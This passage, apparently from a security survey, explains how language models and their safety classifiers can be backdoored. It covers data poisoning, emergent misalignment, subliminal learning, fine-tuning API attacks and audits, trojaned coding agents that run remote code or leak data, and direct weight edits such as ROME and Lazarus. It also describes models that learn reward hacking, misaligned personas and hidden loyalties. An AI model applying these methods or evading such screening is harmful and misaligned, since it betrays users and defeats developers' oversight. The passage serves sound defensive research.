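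They conclude that larger models learn harmful behaviour from even minimal exposure more quickly than smaller ones. Their regressions measure the effect of a given dose of poisoned data, not the smallest dose that would be enough. The datasets were also all the same size, so the study can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their proportion. The results fit the idea, raised by the pretraining experiments, that larger models make up for dilution by learning more from each poisoned example. But the largest model tested had 72 billion weights, far fewer than today's best models.

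### A backdoor in the safety filter

An attacker can also poison the classifier that guards the main model, rather than the model itself. Developers train *constitutional classifiers* on labelled requests, many of them generated from a written list of what the classifier should block. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied what an insider with access to those labels could do. They built classifiers for biological harm on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, using training sets of roughly 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 harmful requests to these training sets. The added requests contained a trigger and were labelled "harmless".

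With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked almost every time at all three sizes. At the largest size, 32 examples are about 0.1% of the data, so a reviewer who reads 100 examples at random has only a 9% chance of finding a poisoned one.

Some of the backdoored classifiers also became easier to fool in other ways, which might reveal the attack to red-teamers, the people a developer asks to try to break its safeguards. With other training sets, the classifiers became only slightly easier to fool, and Bowers and colleagues think red-teamers would probably have missed the change. However, they measured it with fixed collections of attacks, while human red-teamers adapt as they go.

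The result was weaker when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers. With 32 poisoned examples, the classifier let through 67 of 100 triggered requests, and with 128 it let through all 100. The team ran each of these settings only once. A backdoored classifier gives the attacker less than a backdoored assistant would, because the main model may still refuse the requests that the classifier lets through.

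### Narrow examples with broad effects

Poisoned examples don't have to resemble the behaviour they produce. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's responses to a selected set of questions unrelated to code were malicious. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. It largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. So the code alone didn't cause it, and the apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered.

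In a talk a few months later, *Emergent Misalignment*, a member of the team described a stronger effect in GPT-4.1 and early replications in base models and reasoning models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, so this kind of corruption isn't limited to datasets of written answers.

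Researchers disagree about why training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave on other subjects. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that resemble a misaligned character, and could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening them. On this account, the model learns to act as that character, which misbehaves on every subject. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, explain why training would favour general misalignment over just writing bad code. A model can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but only if researchers add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without that penalty, general misalignment lowers the loss further and is more robust to changes in the weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the finding that models trained on different harmful datasets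 also end up with a similar internal representation of misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the villain explanation. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples in the base model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more misaligned answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This result is compatible with a persona that is stronger near the training data. However, they also found no general direction of misalignment that carries over from one model to another, which is harder to reconcile with the findings of Soligo and colleagues.

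The dispute affects how a defender can look for poison. If a common persona drives the effect, the defender can monitor the activity associated with it. If the effect depends instead on how close a question is to the training data, the defender has to ask questions close to the poisoned examples without knowing which examples those are.

Most attackers would not want a model to be openly malicious, since users would soon complain. Betley and colleagues showed that a trigger can hide the malice. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the trigger was present, and the broader misalignment also appeared only then. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published later in 2025, Betley and different colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers about a person's life and tastes. Each was harmless by itself, but together they fitted Adolf Hitler. A model fine-tuned on them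 connected the answers to Hitler and took on his persona.

An *inductive backdoor* leaves both the trigger and the bad behaviour out of the training data. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the benevolent aims of the Terminator, a film character who protects people in the sequels but is a killer in the first film. When they told the model that it was the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the killer's aims. The training examples contained neither that year nor any murderous aim, so the model drew on what it had already learned about the films. An attacker needs a trigger and a behaviour that the model already associates with each other, which leaves fewer choices than an ordinary backdoor does.

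Screening for harmful content finds little in data like this. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses and still made a small research model misaligned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used poisoned data to give models hidden sympathies, and none of 11 screening methods reliably made the data safe. In their experiments, the share of poisoned examples in the data mattered more than the number.

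### When clean data strengthens the poison

If reading the data isn't enough, a developer could train a small model on a suspicious batch and check how it behaves. This test can fail too, because the poison's effect may depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poison that did almost nothing when a model was trained on it alone, but created a backdoor once they diluted it with clean data.

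Their main experiment uses *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by a copy of itself that has the trait. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never for other prompts. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so extra training doesn't explain the difference. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

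Clarke and colleagues think the model could link German to either the name or the task of continuing a number sequence, because the two always occur together in the poisoned lists. The task makes up much more of each example than the name does, and linking German to it takes a smaller change to the weights. That link doesn't show in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number sequences. The clean lists contain the same task without German, so the name is the only link that fits both sets of lists.

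They express this in a simple regression model. The share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × m))

where p is the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, L is about 3%. With 100,000 matching clean examples, it rises to 76%. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, it is just 6%, so the attacker still needs a minimum dose. In the actual experiment, that minimum was about 500.

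The formula is incomplete, because it doesn't predict that a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

The effect isn't limited to number lists. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers put a white patch on some digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. They then tested the patch on other digits, which they had never poisoned. The network mistook 9.8% of these for a 7, and adding clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. In an experiment closer to real safety training, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of *reward hacking*, which means gaming the criterion for success instead of doing the task. Each example included an instruction that encouraged this. When the researchers gave the model the same instruction and asked it unrelated questions, 6.7% of its answers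 were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When four-fifths of the dataset was clean, the figure rose to 15.7%.

This works well only when the clean data resembles the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. But a developer who buys the same kind of task from many contractors would supply closely matched clean data without meaning to. Souly and colleagues couldn't have found this effect in their experiments on refusals, because they paired every poisoned answer with a contrasting refusal. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, mostly with a method that trains a few added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. It is unknown whether the same thing happens in a full post-training run at a large developer.

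### How this compares with poisoning the web

A stranger leaving comments would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, by the estimate in the previous section. A contractor might need only 50 to 100 short examples. At an assumed 20 examples a day, writing them would take less than a week, or less than two weeks if reviewers rejected half. Either attacker would spend almost nothing on computing, because the developer pays for the training.

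A contractor who poisons post-training data is easier to identify than a web publisher, who can stay anonymous and try again. The contractor has signed a contract, receives payments and often submits work through an account that records who wrote what. An employee who poisons the data risks their career and possibly prison. Someone who publishes a poisoned open dataset may be harder to trace, but has to persuade developers to use it.

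An attacker can be much more precise in post-training, by writing an example for the exact situation in which the model should misbehave and including the reply it should give. However, the low counts of poisoned examples apply to simple backdoors, such as a change of language or the loss of refusals. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a secret loyalty may need significantly more poisoned data, because the model has to learn to pursue somebody's interests in situations that the examples don't cover. The experiments on simple backdoors don't test this conjecture.

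Raters, who only choose between answers, would probably find it harder to poison a model than contractors who write the answers. In the usual form of preference training, the developer trains a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then trains the main model to score well with it. According to Clarke and colleagues, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found in 2023 that poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to produce a backdoor that works for every harmful request. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 5% is 5,000, far more than one rater could usually supply. However, Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of post-training attacks, including this one, didn't vary the mix of clean and poisoned data, so success might depend on the number of poisoned examples here too, rather than their percentage.

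Attackers need a different method for reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own answers and they can't plant any. *Insider Training* describes an attack in which poisoned rewards from the grader make the model misaligned. An employee who maintains the grader could carry out this attack, as could an AI agent that a developer has put in charge of scoring, but a contractor who only writes sample answers could not.

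## Fine-tuning by customers and by publishers of open models

Unlike a contractor, someone who controls a fine-tuning run can choose the data and settings. They can poison a quarter of the data, then increase each poisoned example's effect by training on the data several times at a higher learning rate.

An attacker who can test and retry is also much more likely to succeed. Suppose only one run in five produces a backdoor that works reliably and leaves the model's ordinary performance intact. If the attacker makes ten attempts and keeps the best, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

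Who is harmed depends on which copy of the model is altered. A customer of a fine-tuning service alters only a private copy of the developer's model. A publisher of an open model alters the copy that other people download, and an insider at a developer alters the model that every user receives.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, using the same arithmetic as pretraining. This takes a lot of memory because the training program has to store a gradient and usually two running averages for each weight. Many people therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Li and colleagues list LoRA among the methods that let even individual developers adapt large models at fairly low cost.

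The weights in a layer form matrices, or grids of numbers. Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 16,777,216 weights. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product has the same shape as W, and the model then uses the sum:

W′ = W + BA

In practice, the software also multiplies BA by a constant. Together, A and B have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many as W. The number 16 is the rank, which the person running the training chooses. The rank limits how complicated the change can be, because every row of BA is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A. Several of the experiments below show that such a limited change is still enough for a backdoor.

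The trained addition is called an adapter. At two bytes per weight, the adapter for this matrix is about 262 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for W, so people can easily share adapters as separate files. They can also add BA to W permanently. The merged file has the same size and layout as the original, so its format doesn't show that anyone used LoRA. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can publish a backdoored adapter for others to merge into their models, without access to their training.

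### Customers who misuse a private copy

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites fine-tuning services from OpenAI and Google, and one for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku that runs on Amazon's cloud. The list dates from 2025, and developers can withdraw or restrict such services at any time.

The customer uploads examples, the provider trains on them, and the customer then uses the altered model through the same interface. Everyone else keeps using the original, so the usual danger is misuse, in which the customer seeks help that the original model refuses to give. Egler and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which ten examples were enough to make a model answer arbitrary harmful questions. If the customer builds a public product on the altered model, however, any backdoor reaches that product's users.

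Providers screen the examples that customers upload and filter conversations with the finished model. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue that neither measure can be enough if the provider judges examples or conversations one at a time.

The argument is that providers have to allow a wide range of harmless requests, including some that contain harmful text, and that a model can word a harmless answer in several equally natural ways. A customer can give those variations a private meaning and teach it to the model through fine-tuning. Each example then complies with the provider's rules and is something the original model might well have written. The harmful information lies in a pattern across many examples, so a filter that checks them one at a time has nothing to detect. If the provider rejected such examples, it would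 also have to reject honest customers who make the same kinds of request.

Davies and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's service with about 1,000 training examples. The fine-tuned GPT-4o correctly answered 98% of new multiple-choice questions on a prohibited subject. The researchers also built monitors stricter than OpenAI's screening of training data. The monitors blocked at least about two-thirds of the conversations from older attacks that rely on ciphers, but fewer than a fifth of those from the new attacks.

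The experiment gave the customer only narrow help. The customer had to supply four options for each question, so an answer conveyed at most two bits of information. Davies and colleagues think the method extends to free-form answers, but they don't consider it the most practical attack.

The argument also applies only to providers that judge each example separately. Egler and colleagues audited the whole fine-tuning job. They gave the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model to an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read examples, get a summary of the full dataset, question both models and run a set of 330 harmful requests, adapted to what it had found in the data. The agent then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

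The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious jobs and five benign ones. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm in 1% of audits of benign jobs, the auditor caught the malicious jobs 56.2% of the time. Access to the dataset mattered most. At the same false-alarm rate, an auditor that could only read the data caught 23.1%, and one that could only query the models caught 1.4%. Many altered models behave badly only in response to particular prompts, and the training data gives clues to what those prompts are.

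These rates are rough because the five benign jobs were each audited 20 times, so a 1% false-alarm rate is one false alarm in 100 audits. With a threshold that allowed no false alarms, the auditor with every tool caught only 6.2% of malicious jobs, while one with fewer tools caught 45.3%. Egler and colleagues also had ten auditors report to another auditor, with tools only for reading the data and questioning the models. This group caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools.

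Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a burden if malicious customers are rare. Suppose a service handles 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious. At the published rates, the auditor would flag about six of those ten and about 100 of the honest ones, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct. A customer who gets caught might open a new account and try again. If each attempt had an independent 43.8% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three attempts passed would be 82%.

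Honest jobs can also resemble malicious ones. Egler and colleagues found that some of the false alarms had a real basis, because ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Their eight malicious jobs did not include the attack that Davies and colleagues devised, so the experiment doesn't establish that a whole-job audit would catch it. Davies and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can make the pattern harder to find across many examples.

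Someone who wants a model without refusals can also download an open model and fine-tune it themselves, with no provider auditing the process. Fine-tuning services therefore add to the danger mainly when their models can do things that open models can't.

### Publishers who release an altered model

Anyone can download an open model, fine-tune it and publish the result, often claiming that it is now better at some task. A malicious publisher can use this to distribute a tampered model to strangers for very little money.

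In July 2026, news sites reported that a researcher had poisoned an open model for less than $100. The French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* described a backdoor that could let an attacker run code on a user's machine or steal data. ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, traces the story to a demonstration in which Katie Paxton-Fear used ten training examples. The Register covered the demonstration on 16 July.

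Someone who both chooses the examples and trains the model is tampering with fine-tuning, though headlines called this data poisoning. Control over training also makes it less surprising that ten examples were enough, when a contractor might need 50 to 100. Someone with that control can repeat the same ten examples many times and doesn't have to mix them with thousands of clean ones.

A security firm's experiment suggests that $100 is more than enough to backdoor an open model. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes LoRA backdoors in five open models of different designs. Training each backdoor took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, a three-hour run costs $9. The models inserted potentially malicious code whenever the firm asked them to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core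 of the operating system, but behaved normally on every other task the firm tried.

Backdoors like these are more dangerous in coding agents, which carry out commands as well as write code. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team published a warning about such agents, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). It describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can each let an attacker run code remotely.

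*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed experiment on poisoned checkpoints, appeared the same month. The study came from Northeastern University and Microsoft and shares three authors with the warning. The researchers put backdoors into two open models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights. When a backdoored model read material containing the trigger during a task, it issued a harmful command, which the surrounding software executed. The user didn't have to type anything unusual. Depending on the version, the command deleted the user's working files, leaked the commands the user typed or gave the attacker remote access.

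The backdoors needed far more poison than the simpler ones in chat models. Syros and colleagues give the poison rate as a percentage of the number of clean examples. In five well-known open-source projects that were not in the training data, the attack never worked at rates up to 10%, but it worked 33% to 63% of the time at 25% and 84% to 95% of the time at 50%. On tasks like those in the training data, it worked at least 86% of the time at the 25% rate.

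The starting corpus had about 2,400 solved tasks, so the highest rate was roughly 1,200 poisoned examples. The researchers also added a clean counterpart for each one, so 0.5 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 25%, of all the training data was poisoned. A contractor could hardly slip that much into a developer's dataset, but a publisher who controls the training run can easily include it. The experiment doesn't establish whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because both rose together.

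Fine-tuning on this data made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have discouraged people from using them. The researchers then gave the models a short round of reinforcement learning on normal coding tasks. The table shows average scores on two coding benchmarks, in percent, and how often the version that leaks the user's commands succeeded in the unfamiliar projects.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
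|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B, backdoored | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B, backdoored | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. This is roughly true of the smaller model, which ended up better than the original on one benchmark. The larger model's average scores barely changed. It came close to the original on SWE-bench Verified and beat it on TerminalBench-Lite, but in both cases only when the researchers excluded tasks on which it had run out of time. The backdoor survived almost unchanged in both models.

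A publisher can't choose who downloads the model or which coding tool they run it in. Syros and colleagues built their training examples with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Without adjustment, the backdoor also worked 74% to 77% of the time in an open-source tool called Pi, and 37% to 63% of the time in OpenAI's Codex. It carried over to unfamiliar projects only when the models' written reasoning acknowledged it, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could find evidence of it. The researchers suggest that in larger models the backdoor may carry over without this acknowledgment.

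The public sites that host open models scan uploads for ordinary program code, which some file formats can contain and which runs as soon as somebody loads the model. A newer format, safetensors, prevents this problem. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that neither measure examines how the model behaves once it is running, so a file without such code can still contain a backdoored model. A digital signature wouldn't help either if the signer is the attacker. Users also merge adapters and upload the results, which can spread a backdoor to people who have never heard of the original publisher.

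### A base model that leaks its adopters' data

A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own data can't rely on that training to weaken a backdoor, because the model's publisher can design one that exploits the training. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, showed how a tampered base model can leak the data that companies later use to fine-tune it.

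Before release, the publisher trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. The adopter then fine-tunes it on private questions and answers, and the model memorises some of the questions. Once the adopter puts the model online, the publisher sends the secret instruction, and the model repeats the adopter's questions instead of the publisher's. The publisher needs only ordinary user access. The questions are often the valuable part of a dataset, because a thief can get another good model to answer them.

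The researchers tested this on four open models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, using 5,000 private examples for each fine-tuning run. In the best realistic case, they recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word. When they knew the opening word of every question, the figure reached 94.9%. Models without a backdoor can also leak training data, but much less. In one comparison on a model with 7 billion weights, they recovered 9.1% of the questions from a clean version and 39.6% from a tampered one. The tampering didn't noticeably harm the models' general performance.

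The attack depends on a training setting that the adopter controls. By default, several popular open-source fine-tuning tools compute the loss on the question as well as the reply, which makes the model memorise the questions. An adopter who computes the loss only on the reply should remove most of the memorisation that the attack relies on.

None of the other defences that Zhang, Sun and colleagues examined worked well. Asking the model directly to repeat its training data can reveal the backdoor, but a careful attacker can prevent that. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example, reduced the leak but made the models much less useful. Extra passes over the private data could increase the leak, because the model learned the questions better.

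The theft itself could attract attention. The researchers collected 2,000 replies for each opening word they tried, so even a list of 50 words could require 100,000 requests. An adopter that limits each user's requests, or checks its logs for repetitive ones, might notice.

### Insiders who alter a developer's own run

An insider at a developer doesn't have to persuade anyone to download a tampered model, because the developer delivers it to all its users. An employee with access to the training code could change the loss function or the rewards, and so might not need poisoned examples. They may also know which tests the finished model must pass and be able to run them in advance.

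An insider at a large developer has less freedom to retry than a publisher working alone. The developer's training runs use expensive shared hardware and colleagues watch their progress, so the insider would have to explain repeated restarts. The insider could rehearse on a small model first, but a setting that works there may not work at full scale. Code changes and training settings also normally leave records under somebody's name, unless the insider can alter the records. If the change comes early in post-training, the backdoor also has to survive whatever the developer does to the model afterward.

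The reported sabotage by a ByteDance intern is the closest public case, though it disrupted training rather than hiding a behaviour in a model. In a blog post, Banerjee warns against taking comfort in how few sabotage operations are known. Victims don't like to admit that someone compromised their systems, and attackers have no reason to publicise their successes.

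## Editing or replacing the weights directly

An insider who alters a training run has to wait for it to finish while colleagues watch its progress. Someone who can change the finished weight file avoids the wait and the scrutiny, but has to work out which of its billions of numbers to change. In 2022, researchers studying how language models store facts found a way to calculate such a change, and an attacker can use the same method to insert a backdoor.

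### A layer as a store of keys and values

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates that vector layer by layer. In each layer, the attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately using two large matrices. The first matrix helps set the activity levels of thousands of units called neurons. The second turns those levels into an output, which the model adds to the token's vector.

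Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the second matrix, W, as a memory. The neurons' activity levels form a vector k, called the key, and multiplying W by k gives a second vector, Wk, called the value. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key in a middle layer represents the building, and the value carries facts about it, such as that it is in Seattle. On this hypothesis, attention in later layers copies the fact to the position where the model predicts the next word.

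To find which parts of a model matter for recalling a fact, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 prompts about facts it knew. The model gave the correct next token an average probability of 27%, which fell to about 8.5% when they added noise to the tokens that named the subject. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one internal vector at a time to its original value. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 percentage points lost. The feed-forward parts accounted for most of that effect.

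### The rank-one update

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method from Meng and colleagues, makes a layer return a new value v for one key k while changing the layer's other stored associations as little as possible.

Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys the layer already handles, and V a matrix of the values that belong to them. The method assumes that training has made W the best fit between the two, meaning that it minimises the squared difference between WK and V. In that case

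WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The raised T means swapping rows and columns. C describes how often and how strongly existing keys point in each direction. The researchers estimated C by running the model on Wikipedia text.

The edited matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as well as possible, subject to the condition W′k = v. The standard method for minimising something under a condition (Lagrange multipliers) adds one term to the equation, with a vector λ still to be found:

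W′C = VKᵀ + λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = λkᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. To find λ, multiply both sides by k. The left side has to equal v, so v = Wk + λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk. The product (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is a single number, so one can divide by it to get λ and put the result back into the formula:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the value the attacker or editor wants and the one the layer returns now. The rest of the formula determines which keys the correction applies to. The change is one column multiplied by one row, so its rank is one. It has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, except that it comes from a formula instead of a training run.

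Here is a layer small enough to work through by hand. Let C be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula, and let

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], k = (1, 1), v = (0, 3)

The layer currently returns Wk = (2, 1), so the gap is (0, 3) − (2, 1) = (−2, 2). The product kᵀk is 2, and half the gap is (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 1) gives the change [[−1, −1], [1, 1]], so

W′ = [[1, −1], [1, 2]]

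The table compares the two matrices on three keys.

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (2, 1) | (0, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |

The edited key now returns exactly the value the editor wanted. The key (1, −1) is at right angles to the edited key, so it returns the same value as before. The key (1, 0) partly overlaps with the edited key, so the method also changes its value as an unintended side effect.

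C lets the editor move the side effect to where it does less harm. Suppose ordinary text uses the first direction far more than the second, so that C = [[9, 0], [0, 1]] and the formula gives W′ = [[1.8, −1.8], [0.2, 2.8]]. The edited key still returns (0, 3), but the common key (1, 0) now returns (1.8, 0.2), close to its original (2, 0). The output for the rarely used key (0, 1) changes much more, from (0, 1) to (−1.8, 2.8). An attacker therefore benefits from a trigger that rarely appears in ordinary text, because the output for its key can change a lot before anyone notices.

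In a real model, the editor first has to find k and v. Meng and colleagues got k by running the model on the subject's name preceded by various random phrases and averaging the resulting keys. They then used gradient descent to search for a v that made the model output the new fact without changing how it describes the subject in general. This search adjusts only v, and the formula then changes the weights.

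Researchers tested the method by inserting thousands of false statements into GPT-2 XL, each separately. After the edit, the model preferred the false answer to the true one in essentially all cases, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. On prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the statements just as reliably, but reduced that figure to 40.4%.

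ROME has narrow uses, though, because it changes one association at a time and in one direction. A model that has learned a new fact about the Space Needle won't necessarily produce it when asked about Seattle. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes how repeated ROME edits can make a model collapse, and how even an improved version of ROME slowly loses performance as edits accumulate.

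The researchers warned that others could use direct editing to add misinformation. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts a public demonstration of this by the company Mithril Security in 2023. The company used rank-one editing to make GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded the result to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The edited model did as well as the original on standard benchmarks. Anyone who asked the relevant question got the false answer, so the model had no backdoor in the usual sense.

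### From corrected facts to backdoors

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) were the first to treat a backdoor as a fact to be inserted, in *BadEdit*. A backdoor links a trigger to an output much as a fact links a subject to a property. But a trigger has to work in any sentence, and its key varies with the words around it, so a single key-value pair isn't enough.

BadEdit therefore calculates a separate pair from each of 15 poisoned examples and inserts them together. It also calculates a second change from clean versions of the same examples, to protect the model's ordinary performance on the task. It adds the two changes and spreads the sum over several neighbouring layers to make the result more stable. The attacker needs a clean copy of the model and a few examples of the target task, but none of the original training data.

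The procedure took about two minutes, and the researchers report attack success rates close to 100% with small side effects. For comparison, they also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on poisoned movie reviews. Fine-tuning on 15 reviews took 200 seconds and gave a 74% success rate. The rate rose to 97% with 1,500 reviews and 99% with the full 67,349, which took 2.2 hours. In every case, the fine-tuned model's score on an unrelated question-answering test dropped by about a quarter or more.

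This makes fine-tuning look worse than it has to be. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 100 poisoned examples were enough to give newer chat models a backdoor. BadEdit is also only modestly faster when the amount of data is small. Its clearer advantage is that it mostly preserves unrelated abilities, since it changes a small part of the model.

A backdoor in a chatbot has to affect a whole answer, rather than the one word needed to classify a review. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) edits a model so that, when triggered, it does its task and then adds harmful content of the attacker's choosing, in varying words. In a 2024 preprint of *MEGen*, editing a Llama chat model with 7 billion weights took between 37 seconds and about four minutes, depending on the task and on whether the edit used 5 or 30 examples. On summaries of news articles, the backdoor worked 92% to 98% of the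 time. Without the trigger, the harmful content appeared in at most 1.4% of answers on any task.

The attack's success rate varied more than the averages suggest. When the prompt contained a few worked examples, as prompts often do, the rate for sorting news by topic fell from nearly 100% to between 67% and 99%. Using more poisoned examples didn't reliably help. On factual questions, the attack succeeded 94% of the time with 20 poisoned examples but only 63% with 30. An attacker can test for such failures but can't control how other people write their prompts.

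Edits meant to switch off a model's refusals can also fail partway through an answer. Earlier methods chose v so that the model would begin its answer by agreeing. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *DualEdit* that such models often agreed at first and then refused a sentence or so later, which they call *safety fallback*. Controlling the first few words doesn't necessarily control the rest of the answer, because safety training also affects later words.

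DualEdit chooses v to both make agreement more likely and make refusal less likely. The researchers compared it with four earlier editing methods on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using three collections of harmful requests. The earlier methods succeeded on 41% to 75% of requests with the trigger, and DualEdit on 59% to 88%. DualEdit did best in eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, the older method MEMIT did slightly better, although the researchers report that DualEdit always came first. With DualEdit, 18% to 54% of answers still showed safety fallback.

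These figures also include requests that the models would have answered anyway. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 31% of the requests in one collection. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with 100 poisoned examples, it complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger. The two teams used different requests, so their results are only roughly comparable, but fine-tuning seems the more reliable way to remove refusals. It trains the model directly on complete harmful answers, whereas an edit can act only through one vector at the trigger.

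DualEdit's side effects varied by model. Across seven general benchmarks, Llama-2-7B improved slightly, while Qwen2.5-7B lost 3 points on average and 7 on a science test. The attack worked less well when the trigger was in the middle of the prompt.

### Changing a handful of neurons

Researchers have also put backdoors in image classifiers by choosing weights by hand instead of applying a general editing formula. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft applied a similar approach to AI agents with a method called Lazarus. It uses dormant neurons in the last feed-forward layer, which barely affect the model's ordinary output. The attacker rewrites each neuron to respond to the trigger and push the model toward one particular token. A chain of seven such neurons can make the model write a seven-token command. That is long enough to download and run a much longer program, so the damage depends on the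 agent's permissions.

In a model with 8 billion weights, Zeng and colleagues edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, using 23 recorded tasks. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered tests and in none of the ordinary ones. With 23 recorded tasks, the attack worked only 51% of the time on a 27-billion-weight model, although they call that model equally vulnerable. With about 2,400, it worked 84% of the time. The command also has to match the format the agent's software expects. In a format the researchers hadn't used to build the edit, the model got the action exactly right 40% of the time.

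Methods like these need a target the attacker can specify in advance, such as a label, an opening phrase or a command. A secret loyalty has no such target, because the model would have to judge what helps its principal in each situation. These experiments give no evidence that anyone can calculate weights that would produce such a loyalty.

### Letting an AI model do the editing

Until recently, direct editing required someone who understood the mathematics, but that is changing. According to Zeng and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running on the model Opus 4.5, found the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026.

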